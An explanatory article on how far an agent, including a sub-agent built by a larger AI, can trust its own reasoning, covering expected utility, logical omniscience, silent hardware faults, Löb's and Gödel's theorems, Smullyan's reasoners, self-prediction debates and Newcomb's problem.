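# Self-knowledge and self-trust in decision theory: can a sub-agent take its own reliability on faith?

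## What decision theory assumes an agent knows about itself

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the results of a choice are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed most of it with people in mind, but an *agent* in the theory is anything that chooses among actions by reasoning about their results, which can include a computer program. The theory covers the agent's view of the outside world, such as the chance that a bridge will hold, in much more detail than the agent's view of itself. It usually assumes that the agent knows what it believes and wants, draws every conclusion that follows, and makes no mistakes. This simplification is harmless for an ordinary bet, but it matters when an agent has to reason about its own reasoning, especially when one agent builds another and the new agent must decide how far to rely on its own conclusions.

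### The standard model

The model has four ingredients: the actions open to the agent, the outcomes that might result, a probability for each outcome given each action, and a number for each outcome, its *utility*, that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) · u(outcome)

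A rational agent picks the action for which this sum is largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents this rule as the orthodox account of rational choice and uses a choice of holidays to show where the utilities come from. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility depends on how she compares it with a lottery ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and the ticket when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4.

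Suppose someone now offers her a ticket with a 4/5 chance of Cardiff. Its expected utility is 0.8, which is higher than Bangkok's 0.75, so she should take the ticket. If the chance were only 7/10, she should go to Bangkok instead.

### What "perfect self-knowledge" runs together

To follow the rule, the traveller had to know her own preferences and probabilities and do the sum correctly. Describing such an agent as having perfect self-knowledge combines three assumptions: that the agent knows its program, that it knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and that its reasoning and hardware work as they should. An agent can satisfy some of these without satisfying the others.

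When the agent is a computer program, the assumption that it knows itself is literal, because it has its own *source code*, the complete program that fixes what it does for each input. People have no such listing, and the nearest equivalent is knowing their own degrees of belief (or *credences*), utilities and options. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that we are imperfectly reliable about all of these. For example, nobody can tell by introspection whether a credence is .523924357 or .523924358.

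They also show that an agent who is unsure of its own credences can lose money by maximizing expected utility. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is 1/2, but she gives only a 1/2 chance to the claim that this is her credence. She is offered a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain is anything other than 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is 1/2. She calculates the bet's expected value as 1/2 · $2 − 1/2 · $1 = 50 cents, so she accepts. But she loses the dollar in every possible world where she has the beliefs she actually has.

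To repair the rule, Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" decision theories, which calculate expected utility only over the worlds in which the agent's credences, utilities and options are what they really are. Jane then acts as though she were certain what her credence is, however much she doubts it, and turns down the bet. Acting this way is safe because the theory starts from whatever her credence actually is. But the theory does not guarantee that her credence is a good guide to rain.

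An agent could know its program perfectly and still be ignorant of what the program does. Here is a complete program:

> Compute the decimal digits of π up to digit 10^100. If that digit is a 7, accept the offer. Otherwise decline it.

An agent that runs on these three sentences could recite and understand them yet be unable to tell whether it will accept. The definition of π determines the answer, but no known method could compute it on any computer that anyone could build. *Controlling Constant Programs*, an essay on agents that reason about programs, makes the general point that a program may determine its output without the agent being able to figure out what that output is.

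The standard model has no such gap, because the probability axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, and whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. A sensible gambler with no special information would give a probability of 1/10 to the digit being a 7, and would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $20 if it is, since the expected payout is $2. But the definition of π settles whether the digit is a 7, so the axioms require a probability of 1 or 0, and the ticket is worth either $20 or nothing. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory of personal probability much of its modern form, recognized this problem. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking discusses, Savage points out that full compliance with the theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking adds that the problem is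 entirely general and not specific to π.

The model assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Some philosophers defend this as a standard for ideal reasoners. Others want to weaken the probability axioms, and theories of logical uncertainty try to allow probabilities like the gambler's 1/10. Recent work still relies on the assumption. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport on when an agent does not want to modify itself uses logical omniscience in four places.

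The machinery an agent runs on can also be unreliable. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju 2021) describes what Google's engineers call "mercurial" cores, parts of a processor that pass the manufacturer's tests but later miscompute from time to time, with no sign of trouble except the wrong answer. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post on that paper and a similar one from Facebook, reproduces some of the cases. On one core at Facebook, the whole-number part of 1.1^53 came out as 0 instead of 156. The same core got 1.1^52 right, at 142, and the machine's logs showed no errors. A decompression program was using the result as a file size, so it treated some files as empty and never wrote them out.

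The program was correct, and anyone could work out from its text that the machine should print 156. But the actual output also depends on the hardware, and reasoning about the source code cannot reveal a flaw in core 59. If the agent's own deductions run on that core, they are in doubt too.

One of the Google cases gives a stronger reason to doubt that an agent can simply check itself. A core was computing AES, a standard encryption method, incorrectly, but the errors cancelled out when the same core decrypted text it had encrypted. Decrypting that text on any other core produced gibberish. If the core had tested itself by encrypting and then decrypting a message, it would have passed every time.

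Such faults are rare. Google's engineers reported a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines but did not give exact rates. Newer hardware has not eliminated them. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) injected permanent faults into a detailed simulation of a data-centre graphics processor and collected about 25,000 cases in which the output was wrong and no error was flagged. Only about 1% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software often screens for. Roughly half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking but wrong numbers. Because the researchers planted the faults themselves, these shares describe what silent errors look like, not how often they happen. But they suggest that an agent checking its own results for signs of damage would miss most of it. Tung and colleagues say proper detection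 doubles the computation, since it means doing the work twice and comparing the results.

Reliability doesn't need self-knowledge either, for what it's worth. A pocket calculator is extremely reliable and knows nothing about itself at all.

### Outside the problem and inside it

Decision theory has worked well with these three strong assumptions mostly because it usually places the agent outside its problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen and presses the buttons. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he knows what will appear after any sequence of button presses. His problem is to find the best input to a function, written argmax *f*(*a*) in computer science. To solve it, he looks up the score *f*(*a*) of each action *a* and chooses the action that scores highest.

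Alexei's brain is outside the game, and his score does not depend on how he thinks, so he never needs to examine his own program. Nothing in the game can damage his neurons, so we can treat his reasoning as flawless without distorting the game. Even logical omniscience seems a modest idealisation if we imagine a very clever player and a fairly small game, but it is less modest in the formal version. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent like Alexei, considers every computable environment at once and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer inside any of those environments could run it.

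Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world she reasons about, with no screen or controller between her and it. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She is made of the same material as other objects, so what happens to them can happen to her. Which action she takes is also a fact about the world, just as the weather is.

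This last point does odd things to the formula for expected utility. Suppose that Emmy knows her program well enough to work out that she will stay at home. How good would it be to go out? The usual method is to condition on her going out, and the probability of getting wet if she goes out is P(wet and out) / P(out). She is certain she won't go out, so this is 0/0. Her self-knowledge has destroyed the comparison that she needed in order to choose. (In the five-and-ten problem, a relative of this one, an agent takes a $5 note over a $10 note because of a valid proof about its own behaviour.)

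The difference between an embedded agent and an outside analyst comes from what the decision theory gives each of them, not really from the location of the agent's body. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* explains that for an agent that knows it maximises expected utility, the theory is both a method for evaluating its options and evidence about the world, since it also tells the agent what it is likely to do and how any copies of it will behave. An analyst who uses the same theory from outside, to compare agents that may work in quite different ways, has only the method. The analyst can ask without contradiction what would have happened if an agent had chosen otherwise.

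An embedded agent might be able to know its own program, since a program can contain a full copy of its own text. A reader of the version of *Embedded Agency* on the online forum LessWrong asked how Emmy could be certain of her source code, or even that she is a computer, and thought such certainty dogmatic. That seems right for people, but less so for programs. Demski's *Understanding Trust* also gives a practical reason to take the case seriously, because powerful AI systems may gain access to their own code, or to the learned numbers inside their neural networks, and modify themselves. Another commenter on the same post raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that an AI may know its source code perfectly without perfectly knowing the hardware that runs it.

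### A routine that must act on its own verdicts

An agent with a lot to do will often build something to do part of it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that much optimisation works by finding something that can search for a solution and letting it search. Their main worry is that this helper may have goals of its own. But even a helper with exactly the right goals can make mistakes, and that is enough to raise the question of self-trust.

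A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent, the *larger agent*, builds, runs or contains. The larger agent can examine the sub-agent from outside. An agent's later self also counts as a sub-agent, since today's agent also has to leave work to tomorrow's.

Suppose a larger agent manages an archive and compresses old files to save space. It builds a checking routine that inspects each compressed copy and judges it "good" or "bad". If the copy is judged "good", the routine may delete the original. The routine has just judged a copy "good". Should it delete the original?

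Suppose a correct deletion gains 1 unit of utility in saved space, and deleting the original of a ruined copy loses 500. If 99.9% of the routine's "good" verdicts are true, a deletion has an expected utility of 0.999 · 1 − 0.001 · 500 = 0.499, and the routine should delete the original. If only 99% are true, the expected utility is 0.99 − 5 = −4.01, and it should keep the original. The right choice therefore depends on the routine's *reliability*, which is how often its conclusions are true given the program and hardware it actually has.

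The routine has no obvious way to get that number. It can inspect the copy again, but if the fault is the kind Google found in its AES core, the second inspection will give the same result as the first. It can study its own source code, but that won't reveal hardware faults, and any conclusion it draws will depend on the reasoning whose quality is in question. A second routine could check the first, but then somebody has to rely on the second.

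The larger agent can also just tell the routine how reliable it is. Suppose the larger agent tested the routine on a hundred thousand copies whose condition it already knew, and then wrote into the program, as a premise, that 99.9% of "good" verdicts are true. The larger agent has evidence for this premise. The routine cannot repeat the trial, so it can only accept the premise *on faith*, meaning without a proof or evidence that it could check independently. The central question is whether a sub-agent may accept its own reliability in this way, and what it risks by doing so. The premise might be false from the start, or become false when a core goes bad next year. A less obvious danger is that merely adding the premise could upset the routine's other reasoning.

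Explaining how that could happen requires some vocabulary from logic. A *formal system* is a set of axioms (starting assumptions) together with rules for deriving further statements from them. A statement is *provable* in the system if it can be derived from the axioms in finitely many steps using the rules. Logicians write □P for "P is provable". A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a system whose only axiom is that the archive holds 40 files, when it actually holds 41, is consistent without being sound, because it never contradicts itself but its axiom is false.

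Suppose then that the checking routine judges the copy good only when it has proved P, the statement that the copy is good. To rely on its own proofs, the routine needs the principle □P → P, meaning that if P is provable, then P is true. If its system is sound, this holds for every P, though a bad core might still lead the routine to think it had a proof when it had none. By Löb's theorem, however, a system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. So if the routine's system is consistent, the routine cannot prove in it that all its own proofs can be trusted, even though this seems the least that any reasoner could believe about itself.

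## Why a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own reliability

Mathematicians ran into this limit long before anyone asked whether a program could trust itself. In the 1920s they were arguing about which of their methods were safe, because reasoning about infinite sets had led to contradictions, such as the one Bertrand Russell found in the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Some mathematicians wanted to give up much of that reasoning. David Hilbert, the most influential German mathematician of the time, wanted to keep it and prove that it could not lead to a contradiction.

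### What Hilbert wanted

Hilbert's programme was to write all of mathematics as a formal system, so that every proof became a finite string of symbols that anyone could check by following rules. Mathematicians would then prove that no such string ends in a contradiction, using only *finitary* methods, which are roughly calculation with whole numbers and elementary reasoning about finite strings. Even the critics of infinite sets accepted these methods, so a small part of mathematics that nobody doubted would guarantee the consistency of the rest.

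Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness, but it still rules out an important class of false theorems. Suppose a system that can do ordinary arithmetic proves that every even number has a certain property, which a calculation can check for any given number. If 1,000 lacked the property, the system could also prove this by calculation and so contradict itself. A consistent system therefore never proves a false claim of this kind, even if its proof relies on doubtful assumptions about infinite sets.

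Hilbert's plan depended on the restriction to finitary methods. Smullyan (1987) points out in *Forever Undecided* that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Believing a system consistent because it proves itself consistent is like believing a man honest because he claims to be. Hilbert's plan avoided this circularity by using much weaker methods to check the full system. But those weaker methods are also part of the full system, so if they could prove it consistent, the system could prove itself consistent too.

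### Gödel's second theorem

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that the system of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The same argument works for Peano Arithmetic, a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is then a question about numbers, which the system can settle by calculation. So □P becomes a statement of arithmetic: there is a number that codes a proof of P. Gödel then constructed a sentence G for which the system proves

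G ↔ ¬□G

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not". In effect, G means "G is not provable".

Suppose the system proved G. It could check that proof by calculation, so it would also prove □G. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so the system would prove ¬□G too and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means that ¬□G is true, and so is G.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows because the argument in the last paragraph is elementary enough for the system to carry out itself. The system proves "if this system is consistent, then G is not provable", which amounts to "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

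Peano Arithmetic is usually understood to contain all of Hilbert's finitary methods, so those methods cannot prove even arithmetic consistent, let alone the theory of infinite sets. In 1931 Gödel left open whether some finitary argument might lie outside the system, but most logicians have concluded that Hilbert's programme cannot succeed in its original form.

The theorem gives no reason to suspect that arithmetic is inconsistent. Smullyan says we can prove that arithmetic is consistent, but only with methods that arithmetic does not contain. He complains about a popular writer who took the theorem to mean that we can never know whether arithmetic is consistent.

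### Löb's theorem, step by step

The archive routine needed more than consistency. To rely on its proof that a copy was good, it needed □P → P, where P is "the copy is good". The theorem about this principle came from a puzzle that the American logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. What about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability*? It seems that H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, with nothing to decide between them. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered that H is always provable, and his method gives a much more general result:

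> If a system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

For Henkin's sentence the system proves □H → H by construction, so it proves H.

The proof needs three conditions on provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out for Peano Arithmetic. They hold for all statements A and B:

- *Checking.* If the system proves A, it also proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and the system can verify it by calculation.
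- *Combining.* The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A, one more step yields a proof of B, and the system can prove this general fact.
- *Awareness.* The system proves □A → □□A. This is the checking condition again, but now as something that the system itself can prove.

It also needs a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences supplies one for any P, so the system proves L ↔ (□L → P). Now assume that the system proves □P → P. It can then prove each of the following lines:

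1. L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by checking line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), by combining.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), by combining again, inside the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by awareness.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L, by checking line 8.
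10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The derivation uses the assumption only at line 7, and no step depends on what P is about. If the archive routine could prove "if I can prove that this copy is good, then it is good", it could then prove the copy good in ten lines without reading any of it.

A system that proves □P → P for every P therefore proves every P, including both that the copy is good and that it is ruined. Proving it just for the case where P is 0 = 1 is enough to make the system inconsistent. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's.

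A consistent system also cannot prove, for any statement Q, that it will never prove Q. Suppose it proved ¬□Q. Then □Q → Q would follow, because an "if" statement with a false first half is true. Löb's theorem would give Q, and by checking its proof of Q the system could prove □Q, which contradicts ¬□Q. So even when the routine can prove that a copy is ruined, it cannot prove that it will never prove the copy good.

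None of this makes the routine unreliable. Everything that Peano Arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true, so every instance of □P → P is true. But the system can't prove these instances except where it has already proved P, and there they add nothing, because a reasoner with a proof of P can simply assert P. The general principle matters when the reasoner wants to rely on proofs it has not seen, such as those it will find later or those another program will find for it. This is why Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent building a successor.

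### What a stronger system can prove

Methods from outside a system can prove what the system cannot prove about itself. In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano Arithmetic consistent using finitary reasoning and one added principle of induction, which goes further than the one in Peano Arithmetic. Standard set theory proves the stronger result that Peano Arithmetic is sound. It can define truth for statements about whole numbers, then show that Peano's axioms are true and that the rules of proof never lead from truth to falsehood.

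A less demanding way to get a stronger system is to add the missing assurance as an axiom. Call Peano Arithmetic T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent". T₁ proves T₀ consistent in one line. It can't prove its own consistency, because Gödel's theorem applies to T₁ too, so we add "T₁ is consistent" as another axiom to get T₂, and so on. Alan Turing studied such series in 1939, and the logician Solomon Feferman extended this work in 1962, using stronger axioms similar to □P → P.

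Pooling all the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on still doesn't produce a system that can prove its own consistency. A proof has finitely many lines, so a proof that the pooled system is consistent could use axioms only from T₀ up to, say, T₅₀. Then T₅₀ would already prove the pooled system consistent. Since T₅₀ is part of that system, it would also have proved itself consistent, which it cannot do. We can add the pooled system's consistency as a new axiom, and the series continues past infinity in the same way.

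Turing found that for any true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where the test is a calculation, some version of these longer series proves the statement just after the first infinite stage. With his stronger axioms, Feferman extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic. But a program that lists the axioms of an infinite stage can be written in many ways, and Turing's proof chooses one whose behaviour depends on whether the statement is true. A reasoner would have to know whether the statement is true before it could know that the program is a legitimate description of the series. So it cannot establish its own reliability this way without taking something else on trust.

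A single step of the series is useful for a larger agent and its sub-agent. If the sub-agent reasons in T₀ and the larger agent reasons in set theory, the larger agent can prove that T₀ is sound. It can then give the sub-agent the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true". The sub-agent now reasons in a slightly stronger system, but the axiom covers only T₀. If the axiom also covered the new system, including itself, Löb's theorem would apply and the sub-agent could prove anything.

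### Smullyan's reasoners

The theorems so far concern proof, but Smullyan found that they carry over to belief when he replaced "the system proves p" with "the reasoner believes p", written Bp. He did this in a 1986 conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves*, and then in *Forever Undecided*.

Smullyan's stories take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A visiting logician believes this, and also believes that he himself is never wrong. Smullyan calls such a reasoner *conceited*, meaning that for every proposition p, he believes that if he believes p, then p is true (Bp → p). A native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The logician reasons that if the native were a knave, the statement would be false, so he would come to believe that the native is a knight. Since he is never wrong, the native would then be a knight,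 which is a contradiction. He concludes that the native is a knight. But now he believes what the native said he never would, so the statement was false and the native is a knave. The logician has come to hold a false belief that he would have avoided if he had not assumed he was infallible.

A second story retells Löb's proof. A patient's doctor tells him that a cure works by suggestion: if he believes that it will work, it will. The patient trusts the doctor but has no reason to think he will ever believe in the cure. Then a native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." The patient thinks it through:

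- If I come to believe that he is a knight, I will believe what he said. I will also notice that I believe he is a knight, so I will conclude that the cure will work.
- By what the doctor told me, it will then work.
- So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. But that is precisely what he said, so he is a knight.
- I now believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

"The native is a knight" corresponds to L, and "the cure works" corresponds to P. The patient comes to believe that the cure works without any medical evidence, and if the doctor was right, the belief is true. But the same reasoning would make the archive routine just as confident that ruined files were good, and its belief would not repair them.

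The argument requires the patient to draw logical conclusions, notice his own beliefs, and know that he does both. Smullyan calls this a reasoner of *type 4*, and the requirements match Löb's three conditions. The reasoner also needs a suitable self-referential statement for every p. The native's statement in the story was one example, and in arithmetic such a statement exists for every p. Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if he believes Bp → p only when he already believes p. Löb's theorem becomes the claim that every type 4 reasoner with these self-referential statements is modest.

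"Modest" is a slightly misleading word. A modest reasoner can be completely certain of everything he believes, and if he already believes a copy is good, he will agree that believing it good would be correct. He has no such assurance about a copy he has not yet judged. If he accepted that assurance, the reasoning in the patient's story would lead him to a verdict. Smullyan also shows that a type 4 reasoner is modest exactly when he believes that he is modest, so he can know about this limit and still be subject to it.

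A visitor to the island can avoid this problem by giving up the belief that every inhabitant is a knight or a knave. Then nothing follows from the native's remark. Smullyan notes that a mathematical system cannot do the same, because it proves the equivalence behind its self-referential sentence from its ordinary axioms.

The same problem affects models of knowledge. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail once agents can use self-referential sentences. The most common logic of knowledge has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows the axioms. Because this logic also meets Löb's conditions, the agent ends up "knowing" every statement. The usual logic of belief, which has an axiom that beliefs are consistent, makes its agents believe a contradiction. A defender can reply that these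 logics contain no self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach answers that people plainly can reason about such sentences. But people do not draw every consequence of what they believe, so his argument seems stronger against the idealised agent than against anyone's actual claims to knowledge.

### Which conditions a real agent might lack

A program that chooses its actions by proving things about them meets the conditions of Löb's theorem almost by design. Other agents might not meet them.

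The theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic to describe proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes systems much weaker than Peano Arithmetic that meet this requirement. One of them allows induction only for formulas about bounded ranges of numbers and adds an axiom that 2 to the power *x* exists for every *x*. An agent could avoid the theorem by using a still weaker system, for instance one that covers addition but not multiplication. But it would then be too weak to reason about programs in general, which an agent that builds other agents has to do.

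The system must also have a computable list of axioms, meaning that a program can produce them one by one. If we took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the system would be sound and would settle every question about numbers, but no program could list its axioms. An agent that is a fixed program with fixed premises always meets this condition. It is less clear whether an agent that keeps receiving new information does, because its eventual beliefs depend on inputs that its source code does not contain. But such an agent cannot write down exactly what it will come to believe, so it would struggle even to state the claim that all those beliefs are true.

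An agent could instead change what it counts as a proof. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser suggested, in effect, accepting a statement only if it has a proof and its negation has no shorter one. If the system is consistent, it accepts exactly the same statements as before. But it can now prove that it never accepts 0 = 1, because it has a short proof that 0 ≠ 1 and can check that no proof of 0 = 1 is shorter. Gödel's second theorem no longer applies because this notion of proof does not meet all of Löb's conditions. The gain is small, though, because the system still cannot prove that everything it accepts is true. The argument against the conceited logician needed only a self-referential statement, ordinary logic and the ability to notice one's own beliefs, and Rosser's system has all three.

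The condition that real agents most often fail to meet is believing only what they can prove. The forum essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that a purely formal logic is a poor model of how embedded agents reason, and most reasoning, even in mathematics, involves guesses. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies how to make such guesses rigorous. Its main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat the primality of N and N + 2 as independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so we should expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning suggests, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many twin primes, but nobody has proved this.

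An agent that reasons like this can hold that 99.9% of its "good" verdicts are true without proving that any of them are. Löb's theorem does not rule out that belief, because the theorem is about □P → P and the agent is claiming something weaker. But the agent gives up the guarantee that a proof would give. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the twin-prime argument works just as well for primes that differ by 1, where it also predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1. That prediction is wrong, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. An agent's estimate of its own reliability could be wrong in the same way, because of a connection between its errors that it has not yet noticed.

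## Agents that are given their own source code

Long before anyone wrote about programs that can read their own source code, philosophers disagreed about a simpler kind of self-knowledge, namely whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while still deciding. For example, can Emmy think it 70% likely that she will go out while she is still making up her mind?

### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

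Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that no adequate model of her decision should contain such a probability. Emmy picks the act she likes best, and how much she likes an act depends on what she expects it to lead to, not on the probability that she will do it. So nobody could work out that probability from her choices or preferences.

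People do seem to talk about how likely they are to do something. Spohn's example is a man who says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn reads the remark as a prediction about the man's circumstances. The man doubts that the weather will be warm enough, or that anyone will offer him 1,000 marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place.

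Spohn's ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts also rules out some other probabilities. Suppose Emmy thinks she has a 0.5 chance of getting wet if she goes out and a 0.1 chance if she stays in. If she also puts her overall chance of getting wet at 0.3, her probability of going out must be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. Spohn therefore has to bar her from assigning an overall probability to getting wet, or to anything else that depends on what she does.

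Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the view. The *weak thesis* is that an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The *strong thesis*, which Spohn defends, is that she gives them no probabilities at all.

Spohn's second argument for the strong thesis is about bets. If Emmy thinks $45 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, her probability for rain is 0.45, the ratio of the price to the prize. Rabinowicz's example shows why this fails for her own acts. Suppose act A is worse than act B by 4 units of utility. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, which makes A the better act, so she buys the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio but gains her only 2, so she turns it down. No ratio describes her willingness to bet on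 A, and Spohn concludes that she has no probability for it.

Rabinowicz replies that the argument works only if Emmy is certain that she would do A after buying the bet, which means she must be certain of her own rationality. But if she is certain that she will act rationally and can work out which act is rational, she is certain what she will do, which contradicts the weak thesis. On this reading, Spohn's case against self-prediction depends on a large amount of self-trust.

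The American philosopher Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", had a different argument, which he restated in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she chooses *a*. She can buy it at any price up to $1, choose *a*, and lose nothing. Her fair price is therefore $1, so her probability of choosing *a* is 1. But Levi also holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain she won't do it, so *a*, the rational act, is her only option. A theory of rational choice would then never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi would rather deny that she has probabilities for the acts she is choosing between.

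Rabinowicz thinks this confuses two kinds of willingness. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent might be willing to buy the ticket and choose *a* as a package without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. Levi answers that the agent is choosing the whole package, so she has no room for doubt about part of it. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that betting prices don't measure what an agent believes about the act she is choosing, though it doesn't follow that she has no belief about it.

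In his 2007 reply, Levi comes close to accepting this. He says an agent could have such probabilities without being incoherent, but that they would be useless for deliberation. Rabinowicz had already suggested some uses. An agent might spend little time on an option that looks unattractive and she is unlikely to choose anyway. The probabilities also help to explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. As he leans towards Aleppo, he thinks Death is more likely to be there, so he starts to prefer Damascus, and then the same happens in reverse.

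In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), James Joyce also rejected Levi's account of how to measure belief. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, and Joyce was defending it against the charge that it forces agents to predict their own acts. A passage in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) explains why such predictions would do no harm. The probability of an act "washes out" of its expected utility, so an agent who follows the formula never reasons "I will probably do this, so I should."

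In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) examines the main arguments for the strong thesis and rejects them all. Katia Vavova, in a commentary on Hájek, takes his verdict to be that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and has only bad arguments in its favour. Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, are more conciliatory and think much of the dispute depends on what each side means by its terms.

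If the strong thesis is true, the archive routine only has to avoid predicting the choice it is making now. Levi lets an agent predict its own later choices just as it predicts other people's, so the larger agent may assign a probability to what its routine will do. The routine may also estimate how many of its past verdicts were true. The weak thesis matters more for a program, because one that can read its own source code might *prove* what it is about to do.

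### Why give an agent its own program?

The reason for giving an agent its own source code came from problems in which other parts of the world depend on how the agent thinks. The most famous is *Newcomb's problem*. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only the second box, and is empty otherwise. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always gets $1,000 more than taking only the second. But almost everyone who takes only the second box leaves with $1 million, while almost everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

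With a human agent, we simply have to assume that the predictor is reliable. If the agent is a program, we can say how the prediction works: the predictor runs the program and sees what it does. The whole problem then becomes a program too:

The agent is run twice. If it answers "one box" on the first run, $1,000,000 goes in the second box. Otherwise the second box is left empty. If it answers "one box" on the second run, the second box is paid out. Otherwise both boxes are paid out.

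An agent that knows its own source code can recognise that the same calculation produces both the prediction of its choice and the choice itself, so it can work out that the two will match. It can also work out that a copy of itself, choosing separately in another room, will make the same choice.

Giving a program its own source code might seem impossible, since the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The solution is to store part of the text once and use it twice. This sentence does it in English:

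> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can be rewritten so that it can work with its own complete text, a result known as the recursion theorem. Two programs can also contain each other's text, so the agent and the world can each have the other's source code. Gödel's self-referential sentences use essentially the same method.

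A quine gives the agent its own source code but not the results of running that code, which may be as hard to work out as a distant digit of π.

### An agent that searches for proofs

A forum essay of 2010 by a writer with the username cousin_it, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, describes an agent that uses its source code to make a choice. It builds on earlier online work, including Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every observation it might make. Both the agent and the world are fixed programs, and the agent has the text of both, so it has nothing left to learn about either except what follows from the text. It works like this:

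1. Search every proof up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if my program answers *a*, the payout is *u*".
2. Find the theorem with the largest payout *u*.
3. Answer with the *a* in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent soon proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one box.

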